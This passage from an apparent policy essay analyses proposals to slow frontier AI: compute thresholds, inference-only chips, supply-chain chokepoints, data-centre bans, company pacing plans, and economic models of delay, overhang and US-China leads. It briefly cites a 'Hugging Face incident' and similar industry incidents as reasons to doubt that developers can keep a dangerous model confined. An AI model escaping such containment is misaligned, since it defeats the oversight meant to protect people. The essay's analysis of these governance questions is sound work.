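2. Members locate existing AI chips with the help of sales records, power monitoring, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. They also track every new chip from the fab onwards.
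3. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors there check whether the chips are training models or only running them.
4. The coalition bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
5. Members also restrict research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, or that would make cheating harder to detect.
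6. If a country breaks the rules, the others can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt its AI development.

The ban is strict enough that it would be illegal to repeat the training runs for DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same amount of compute. People could keep using existing models.

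The 16-chip limit supports the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP better than it supports the approval requirement above 10^22. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a permitted cluster could not quickly break the ban. But they reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so developers could carry out many runs that need approval without getting it. Linking small clusters over a network would allow larger runs, and *The Closing Window* (2026) lists such distributed training among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI.

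The restrictions on research are the most intrusive part of the agreement, but the agreement would not last long without them. OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, the training run would have used about 500 times the agreement's upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, in less than six years a run at that threshold would be enough to produce an equally capable model. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would be enough in less than three. Limiting clusters to 16 chips would not stop algorithmic research, because many innovations need fewer chips than that.

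### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford published a working paper on a pause that they would build into the chips themselves. Three of them described it in a newspaper article, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which also appeared in English in Mint. Fithian and Holliday gave more detail in an interview with Nautilus. Their plan has these steps:

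1. The United States and China agree to stop training new frontier models for perhaps ten years. Each does so only if it can confirm that the other has stopped.
2. Fabs stop making training-capable chips, which include the ones Nvidia sells for today's data centres.
3. Governments register nearly all the existing chips. Companies list such expensive equipment in their purchase records and tax returns, so the chips are fairly easy to trace. Inspectors then check that their owners are not using them for training.
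4. Fabs make *inference-only* chips instead. These run finished models quickly but restrict the operations that training needs. Designers could also make them run only models that have passed safety standards.
5. As the new chips arrive, owners retire the old ones, so that nobody can use them to restart the race.
6. Scientists can still use some training-capable chips for declared research at internationally governed sites.

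The simplest kind of inference-only chip has a model's weights built into its circuits. Those weights can't be changed, so the chip can't train a new model. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, already makes one. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that the company's HC1 holds a Llama model with eight billion weights and produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Taalas measured this itself, and nobody had published an independent test.

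The HC1 is evidence that the idea works for a small model, but frontier models are far larger. At the HC1's density, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 350 chips, which would have to pass data to one another quickly. Such chips have also made little commercial sense because new models appear every few months. Eichengreen and colleagues argue that a pause would change this, because a model would stay current for years.

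Fixed weights make safety repairs harder. If someone found a dangerous flaw in an approved model, its developer could not simply send out a corrected version. The HC1 has some memory for small adjustments to the model, but a serious flaw might require replacing the chips.

Inference can also make up for some of the missing training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can perform like a frontier model if it makes many attempts at a problem, reasons at length or works within a system of agents. A world full of fast inference chips would have plenty of computing power for this. So although the pause would stop new models from appearing, existing ones would probably keep improving at some tasks.

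### Machines and materials as a brake

Eichengreen and colleagues rely on a supply chain with several narrow points. ASML's EUV machines are too big to smuggle easily, since shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML buys the mirrors for them from one German optics company, Zeiss. Refined rare earth metals come from only a few countries, and high-purity quartz, used to make the vessels that hold molten silicon, comes from a handful of places.

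Withholding mirrors would stop ASML from building new machines, but fabs would keep printing chips on the ones they have. Stopping those machines would mean withholding spare parts and repairs, or switching them off. *Building the Pause Button*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, claims that the machines already have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. Withholding quartz would also disrupt existing factories, but only after the industry had used up its stocks.

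Restricting materials is an imprecise way to slow frontier AI, because the same quartz and rare earths go into chips for cars and phones. A quartz supplier also can't tell whether its product will end up in a chip that can train AI models or one that can only run them. The hardwired pause needs fabs to keep working, so its supporters can't simply cut off the fabs' materials. They would have to inspect the fabs and reserve the threat of a cutoff for a country that breaks the agreement.

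No government controls all of these points. The Netherlands and Germany could block the supply of lithography machines, while China has more influence over materials. This split helps an agreement that all of them support, since each can punish a country that cheats, but it makes any one country's attempt to slow the others much weaker. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. He thinks outsiders could slow a superpower determined to keep expanding its AI industry, but that making it pause would be very hard.

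Limits on production also support limits on training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if compute keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year, the computing power of a government that secretly diverts 1% of it also doubles every year, while the frontier it has to overtake stays fixed.

Acting early would make this easier. *The Closing Window* judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. It also warns that governments could lose this advantage if someone invented a way to make AI chips without giant factories, although that is speculative. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, favours stopping chip production because fabs are harder to hide than data centres, which it says are easy to hide. Its claim about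 data centres is fair for small ones but too strong for the largest.

### Stopping data-centre construction

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States and ban related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. They say the bill would stop a global race that could eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or produce an AI that destroys the planet.

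That bill is aimed at AI itself, whereas many local campaigns against data centres aim to protect electricity bills and water supplies. The restrictions they propose can look the same, but a data centre with its own power plant and recycled cooling water would address most of the local objections and none of the concerns about a race. The bill's ban on exports is further evidence that it targets AI, since sending chips abroad uses no American water.

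A moratorium on data centers over power or water may slow AI by accident, but not reliably. A company that can't build in one county can try the next, and the moratorium would end when the grid expanded, whether or not alignment research had progressed.

Even a national ban on building data centres would leave existing ones running. Their owners could replace old chips with more efficient ones to get more computing power from the same electricity supply, and could move chips from serving customers to training. The ban would therefore slow the growth of computing power without limiting how much of it goes into the next frontier model. If other countries kept building, it would also move some of the industry abroad, which is presumably why the bill covers exports.

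### The debate in 2026

The idea of a slowdown gained credibility on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in the Washington Free Beacon), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

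The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, bases its case on three claims: frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. A reader who rejects any one of these claims can reject the conclusion. But preparing to slow down requires giving up much less than slowing down does, so it is easier to justify if the first claim is uncertain. IFP recommends, among other things, that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on verification.

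In September, Amodei went further and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, although he expected progress to "still seem fast". Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, welcomed the appeal but suspected it might be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation. She objected to letting companies that profit from AI decide how much risk society should accept.

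Amodei called for regulation at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contends that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. Diario TI reports that he wants a law requiring frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except in safety work. Under his proposal, regulators could also block a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic had meanwhile postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

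Amodei prefers these capability thresholds to limits on computing power. He supports chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres, so he would restrict physical inputs to restrain a rival country, but not as the main way to slow development at home. His thresholds would depend on reliable tests of capability, and he does not propose specific values for the thresholds.

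Others would change how companies use their chips without limiting the number of chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. A rule would limit the share of compute used for research on new capabilities. In their example, this share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a limit of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year.

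Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough, and would use it to negotiate something more durable. They write for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI's development and has also considered stricter rules. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* begins with a temporary pause in which companies might have to spend all their compute on inference. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes another option, which reserves at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, and a third, which makes companies wait, for example nine months, before using a new model for AI research.

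The main disagreement is about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks stopping is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes developers can build AI safely. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that very low risk would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore argues that the United States should pause now and seek an international agreement. Amodei's slower pace might be enough if researchers were a year or two from solving alignment, but nobody has established how far away they are.

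### Would a slowdown hold?

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that slows down alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Companies also face financial pressure not to slow down. Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to an estimated $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and investors expect returns on such sums. This is a good argument against voluntary restraint, and therefore for rules that bind every company.

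Countries face the same problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would catch up in about a year, although ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than many people expect. A slowdown much longer than a year would need China's agreement, and both governments would be tempted to cheat. Eichengreen and colleagues argue in Mint that because the two countries would deal with each other for years, a country could gain less by cheating once than it would lose if the agreement ended, provided that each would notice the other's cheating.

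The Washington Free Beacon doubts that treaties work. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when countries ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four more have acquired them since. The article mostly credits American military protection for other countries' restraint, because it persuaded allies that they didn't need a bomb. That is reasonable, but four new nuclear states in more than fifty years would count as success for a plan that only has to last ten. The harder lesson for AI is that countries got protection in return for giving up the bomb, and supporters of a pause have said less about what they would offer.

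Better algorithms limit how long any of these agreements could last. *Is a pause enforceable?* estimates that, if nobody actively hides the chips, enforcement breaks down when a forbidden training run needs only about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. Suppose that surpassing today's frontier takes the equivalent of a million H100s. Efficiency would then have to improve a hundredfold before enforcement broke down:

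- If it triples every year, that takes about four years.
- If it improves tenfold a year, that takes two years.
- For the pause to last ten years, it could improve by no more than about 58% a year.

Recent estimates of progress are well above 58%. A pause would probably slow that progress, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. The number of training-capable chips that anyone could hide would also fall as old ones wore out, though active concealment would push that number up. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of a pause depends on the pace of efficiency gains. Their figure of a decade or more looks optimistic unless an agreement also restricts research, as MIRI's does.

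Among supporters, Scher and colleagues say the political will for a slowdown does not yet exist, and Holliday says it may be the hardest part of the hardwired pause. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that it might appear quickly once AI begins to transform the world. If it did, governments could act only with the tools they already had, which is a practical reason to develop chip tracking and inspection methods before deciding whether to use them for a slowdown.

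### What a slowdown would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about medicine, each year of delay would mean the deaths of people AI could have saved, most of whom would never know that the delay was the reason.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers", but that people have to avoid AI's risks if they want to benefit from its growth. The group's Plan A would have the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. By then the world would already have most of the benefits such experts can provide. MIRI's agreement would stop frontier development much earlier. Scher and colleagues accept that this gives up beneficial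 capabilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They consider it worthwhile because they think racing ahead could end in human extinction.

The hardwired pause would sacrifice less than MIRI's agreement in one respect, because the world could keep expanding its use of approved models. Hospitals and businesses have not yet found every use for the models they have. But many of the cures Amodei hopes for may need models that nobody has trained, and running today's models on faster chips would not be a substitute for those new models.

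A pause might also outlast its purpose. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes short-lived moratoria, such as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA, from those that become indefinite bans, and describes an indefinite pause on AI as substantially worse than a brief one. Some critics fear that a global authority strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course creates more.

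A fixed end date reduces this danger, and both Plan A and the hardwired pause roughly outline one. MIRI's agreement ends only when experts judge that it is safe to continue AI development, so sceptical experts could extend it for decades. After ten years of the hardwired pause, there might be few training-capable chips left, and fabs would need time to make more. This shortage would prevent a sudden race when the pause ended, but it would also make it easier for governments to let the pause continue.

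Some companies would want a pause in training to continue. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists, because nobody would be allowed to train a better competitor, and propose regulation to stop these developers from exploiting their position. Without it, the developers best able to advise a government on whether to resume training would also profit most from the pause.

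## Does delay reduce the risk or only postpone it?

Slowing the spread of capable models, keeping careless developers out and slowing the frontier all provide more time, but time alone doesn't make AI safer. A delay reduces risk only if safeguards improve faster than other dangers and lost benefits accumulate. Those safeguards might include alignment research, companies' security, or the defences that people build during the adaptation buffer. If none of them improves, the delay only postpones the original danger, while the other dangers and lost benefits still accumulate.

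### When waiting pays

An invented example shows how this condition works. Suppose that advanced AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if developers built it today, and that safety work halves this chance every five years. Each year of delay costs 0.2 percentage points, which covers both other dangers and missed benefits, converted into the same unit. Ending the restriction costs another 2 points, because developers rush to use the chips and methods that have piled up (the compute overhang). After *t* years, the net gain in percentage points is:

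10 × (1 − 2^(−t/5)) − 0.2t − 2

| Length of delay | Saved by safety work | Cost of waiting | Cost of overhang | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.9 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 years | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2 | +2.0 |
| 14 years | 8.6 | 2.8 | 2 | +3.8 |
| 40 years | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2 | 0 |

A one-year restriction is worse than none, because a year of safety work prevents less loss than the overhang causes. The gain is largest with a restriction of about 14 years. After that, so little risk remains that another year of safety work prevents less loss than another year of waiting causes.

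The example makes short restrictions look worse than they probably are, because one year would leave a smaller overhang than ten.

### Can safety research advance without frontier models?

The result reverses if researchers can't make progress during the restriction, perhaps because the problems that matter appear only in models more capable than any they have. The risk then stays at 10%, and a five-year delay loses 3 points. If research continues at half speed, so that the risk halves every ten years, the gains and losses from a five-year delay roughly cancel out.

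*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a reason to expect safety research to progress slowly until the most dangerous systems exist. Before then, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know which designs will matter. Once developers have a system that could become superintelligent, researchers can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". He assumes very fast progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year, before the easier problems run out. If these assumptions are right, a pause would be most useful after developers have such a system and before they deploy it widely.

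A ban on larger training runs would probably slow safety research without stopping it, at least for some years, because researchers could still work on the unsolved problems of today's models.

However, if the hardest problems appear only in the most advanced systems, as Scher and colleagues expect, researchers would learn the most from the systems that are most dangerous to study. They would benefit only if developers could keep such a system confined, and the Hugging Face incident is a reason to doubt that developers could do so reliably.

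The method of delay matters too, because a general shortage of chips also affects safety researchers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer a policy that would come into play if automated AI research became dangerous enough. It would give companies incentives to shift effort from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. In the invented example, if this shift made the risk halve every two and a half years, even a one-year delay would gain about 0.2 points. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the policy's benefits would outweigh its downsides.

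### How much risk is worth accepting?

No amount of safety work is likely to bring the risk to zero, so someone has to decide when it is low enough. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, each year of use raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of human extinction. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of use gains *g* and costs *δ* × *v*, so society should stop when:

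v = g/δ

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so *v* is about 6. This ratio rises as people get richer. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, and society should use the AI until *v* reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, and society shouldn't use the AI at all.

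A second model asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because people weigh years of life gained directly against years of life lost. Greater concern for the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI does.

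Jones made up the risk figures for illustration. He also keeps the danger fixed in his models, so they can help us judge how much risk to accept at the end of a delay, but not whether to delay. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk as far as it can. Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (2024), and with corrected code from August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

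### Waiting in order to learn

Delay can also be useful if people learn during it how dangerous a technology is, even if the technology itself gets no safer. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Let *μ* be the believed probability that a disaster is coming, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would strike if it were. While nothing goes wrong, the belief falls:

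dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

For example, if people start with a 20% belief and λ is 10% a year, ten quiet years reduce the belief to about 8%. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

A technology that could bring faster growth should often spread *more* slowly if the possible damage is large, because its capacity for harm grows with its usefulness and a short delay gives up little compared with the long-run gains.

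The case for waiting depends heavily on the assumption that society learns equally fast however widely it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mostly for simplicity, though they argue that people can recognise many misuses before full adoption. The assumption is plausible for a policy that slows wide use while a few developers keep experimenting. But if people learn about AI's dangers mainly by using it, a restriction also slows the learning. Ten years without incident would then be poor evidence of safety, because hardly anyone would have used the technology.

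The model also gives a reason for caution about chip limits. In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage, and the best remedy varies by sector. For instance, a government might keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. A uniform rule, such as a general limit on chips, can help but usually can't achieve the best outcome.

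### Why faster growth might be safer

Economists also have an argument against slowing down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Suppose that the yearly risk *δ* depends only on the level of technology *A*. The total risk a civilisation accumulates is the risk at each level multiplied by the time it spends there:

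cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Faster progress reduces the total risk of catastrophe by shortening the dangerous period. If that period carries a 1% risk each year, a civilisation that takes 50 years to get through it has a 39% chance of catastrophe, while one that takes 25 years has a 22% chance. Stopping altogether would leave it at risk indefinitely. This argument assumes that technology eventually becomes safe, because if it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

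Growing wealth is one reason to expect later periods to be safer. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as an economy grows.

Some dangers come from making a new technology rather than living with it. If each invention is a single gamble, making it sooner or later doesn't change the odds, and the only way to avoid the risk is not to make it. The first attempt to build a superintelligent system looks mostly like this kind of danger. Delay alone doesn't reduce the risk, but it helps if researchers can improve the odds in the meantime.

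Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample, in which safety improves with time instead of with technology. Suppose the yearly risk is A/(1 + t)^2, where t is time and A is the level of technology, which grows as (1 + t)^k. If *k* is below 1, the total risk is finite and civilisation may survive. If faster growth raises *k* above 1, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe becomes certain. People who want a pause to allow time for alignment research have something like this in mind.

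Their main result also concerns speeding up every technology together, including vaccines and safety tools. They accept that supporting protective technologies while discouraging dangerous ones may work better than changing the speed of everything. The result is therefore a stronger objection to general stagnation than to slowing AI alone, unless AI produces the vaccines and safety tools. In the later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high, so growth could still be too fast.

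Computing power may also help dangerous projects more than safe ones. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the paper, cites AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and benefits more from extra computing power. If he is right, a limit on chips could reduce risk even where a general slowdown would not.

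### Whose lives count?

Bostrom's paper gives the strongest argument for a short delay, and it considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it at once would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone were below 97%:

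(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Waiting is a separate question from never launching. Let *p* be the risk today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and let *m₀* and *m₁* be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

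If the result is negative, launching at once is best. The formula gives these waits:

| Time for safety work to halve the risk | Wait if the risk starts at 10% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 5 years | None | 8.8 years |
| 10 years | None | 9.6 years |
| 20 years | None | 5.9 years |
| 50 years | None | None |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk starts high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting does little to reduce the risk.

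With a 10% risk that halves every five years, launching immediately is best under this formula, whereas waiting about 14 years was best in the invented example. The main difference is the loss from each year's delay, which was 0.2 points in the example but is about 2.4 with Bostrom's figures, because 2.5% of people die each year and he assumes that superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching against the background risk of waiting, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. It also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

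In Bostrom's model, valuing the near future more than the distant future usually lengthens the best wait before launch, and so does aversion to gambling with one's life. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it. When he includes the safety windfall, the best pause once the system exists is often a few months to a few years. If officials can also test the system, they do better to base the launch date on the results than to fix it in advance, although the tests he models can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

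People's interests also conflict. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and Jones points out that the poor gain more from higher consumption. Bostrom suggests that a pause could last too long if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, because each new group of leaders may postpone the launch again.

The biggest omission in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations. In a preface to an online version, he says he had planned a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk but set it aside. His earlier work showed that very long delays could in theory be best from that standpoint. Extinction would prevent all future lives, whereas a decade's delay would only postpone the benefits for most of them. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom rejects the support for speed in Bostrom's paper as "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is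 58 and thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65, so even someone who considers only living people can disagree with Bostrom about the odds.

### What piles up during a restriction

Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. If chips and algorithms keep improving while developers can't train new models, AI may advance explosively when the pause ends, before people have had a chance to adapt to weaker systems.

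The size of the jump depends on what governments restrict. Suppose a restriction lasts five years, the world's stock of chips would otherwise double every year, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Over those five years, the stock of chips would grow 32-fold without the restriction, and efficiency would grow 243-fold.

| What governments restrict | Progress at the frontier in five years | What is waiting at the end |
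|---|---|---|
| New chips, but not training | 243-fold, from better methods | No unused chips; fabs have to make more |
| The size of training runs, held at today's level | 243-fold, from better methods | 32 times as many chips |
| All frontier training | None | 32 times as many chips and 243-fold better methods, equivalent to nearly 7,800 times today's compute |

Limiting chips leaves the smallest overhang, because developers can't stockpile hardware and they use better methods as they appear. But it gives safety researchers less time than a ban on frontier training, because the most advanced models keep improving. A ban stops that progress but leads to a much larger jump later.

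These figures are probably too high. Researchers with fewer chips or smaller training runs would improve their methods more slowly, and most of the extra chips would be serving customers when the restriction ended. A developer would also need enough electricity and data for a much larger run. However, a chip limit can leave factories idle and money unspent, so production might recover unusually fast.

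Capping the share of compute that goes to research creates little overhang but also little delay. A formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* implies that if total compute doubles every year, permanently halving the research share delays any milestone by at most one year, because growth in the total makes up for the smaller share.

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 suggests that a backlog can form during a pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons late that year but kept designing them. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, it carried out dozens of tests within about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. This resembles a ban on AI training that lets chips and methods accumulate. The backlog doesn't explain the whole burst, because the Berlin crisis also encouraged a show of force. The recombinant DNA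 moratorium of 1974 ended more calmly, but it was much shorter. We can't tell from either case how large a jump in AI would be after a ban ended.

Supporters of a pause reply that governments can limit chips as well as training, as the hardwired pause would. Governments can also restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose, so that fewer new methods pile up. Supporters add that even a harmful overhang may be worth accepting. In the invented example, its harm would have to exceed 4 points, twice the assumed amount, to outweigh the benefit of a five-year delay.

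Governments could also lift a training ban in stages. After the five years in the table, they might first allow training runs 243 times smaller than today's largest. With better methods, these runs would produce models about as capable as today's largest runs do. If governments then doubled the limit every six months, developers would take about six and a half years to use up the overhang. This works only while governments can enforce the limits. If a country withdraws during a crisis, as the Soviet Union did in 1961, its rivals will have a strong reason to use their whole overhang at once.

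## Is keeping one country or company ahead a safety aim?

A government that expects its rivals to speed up whenever it slows down has a reason to get well ahead of them first. Denying them AI chips is one way to do that, and supporters of American chip controls on China often present it as a safety measure. They tend to conflate two arguments.

The national-power argument is that AI will help decide wars and economic contests, so a country is safer if its rivals don't have better AI. The caution argument is that a leader has time to test its models and study their flaws before anyone overtakes it. A lead serves caution only if the leader gives up some of it to do this work, but the national-power argument favors keeping every month of it.

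A company can also use the caution argument to justify its own lead. Export controls don't help it stay ahead of domestic rivals, who can buy the same chips.

### Amodei's case against selling chips

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made both arguments. At Davos in January 2026 he compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea for the sake of Boeing's profits, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). He also said the United States couldn't slow down, because its adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

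In a letter of 27 July, reported in *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), Amodei argued that China can't build better models than the American ones without American chips, because it makes few advanced chips and more compute produces more capable models. He said distillation gets around this only partly. His main fear was that authoritarian governments would gain permanent military superiority or severely repress their own citizens, and the misuse of AI for cyber or biological attacks was a secondary concern. His argument is almost entirely about power. So was Chhabra's (2025) Senate testimony, also for Anthropic, in which Chhabra called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

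By September, Amodei also wanted democracies to widen their lead as far as they can because a bigger lead would give them the "breathing room" to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites this passage from his essay on pacing, along with his warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In the same essay, Amodei still asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted by Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

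Amodei's third claim in the September essay is that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". If that is true, an American lead would be safer even if nobody slowed down. But he also says there that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may still be more careful than Chinese ones, but Amodei needs evidence for that.

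The national-power argument has gaps too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what a country would lead in. Building drones takes minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers as well as a model that scores high on tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to accept models one or two years behind the American ones and win by putting them into robots, drones and missile systems sooner. If that plan works, a lead in frontier models brings less power than Amodei assumes. This objection doesn't affect the caution argument, which depends only on who is likely to build a dangerous model first.

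### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead, measured in months of progress at its normal speed. It slows to a fraction *a* of that speed, while the follower advances at a fraction *b*. The gap then shrinks by b − a months every month, so the follower catches up after:

T = L/(b − a)

Over that period the leader makes only aT months of progress, so it has gained (1 − a)T months of extra time. With a lead of seven months, the results are:

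| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Months until caught | Extra months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 7 | 7 |
| Half | Full | 14 | 7 |
| Three-quarters | Full | 28 | 7 |
| Half | Three-quarters | 28 | 14 |
| Half | Half | Never | No limit |

If the follower keeps its pace, the leader's seven-month lead gives it exactly seven extra months to slow down, whether it takes them all at once or spreads them over years. This is a precise version of Amodei's warning. To gain more time, the leader needs the follower to slow down as well.

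A follower that learns from the leader's work might slow down too without any agreement, because a slower leader gives it less to learn from. Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Seven months falls short of that, but 14 would be enough. However, the table assumes the leader uses up its whole lead. If the leader wanted to finish three months ahead, it could give up only four months of its lead, and at half speed it would lose those in eight months if the follower kept its pace.

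### How far behind China is

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis of an American slowdown puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 if they couldn't follow American work. It gets there as follows:

1. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Because Epoch goes by release dates, the analysis adds two months for models that American companies keep private.
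2. The think tank IFP estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months.
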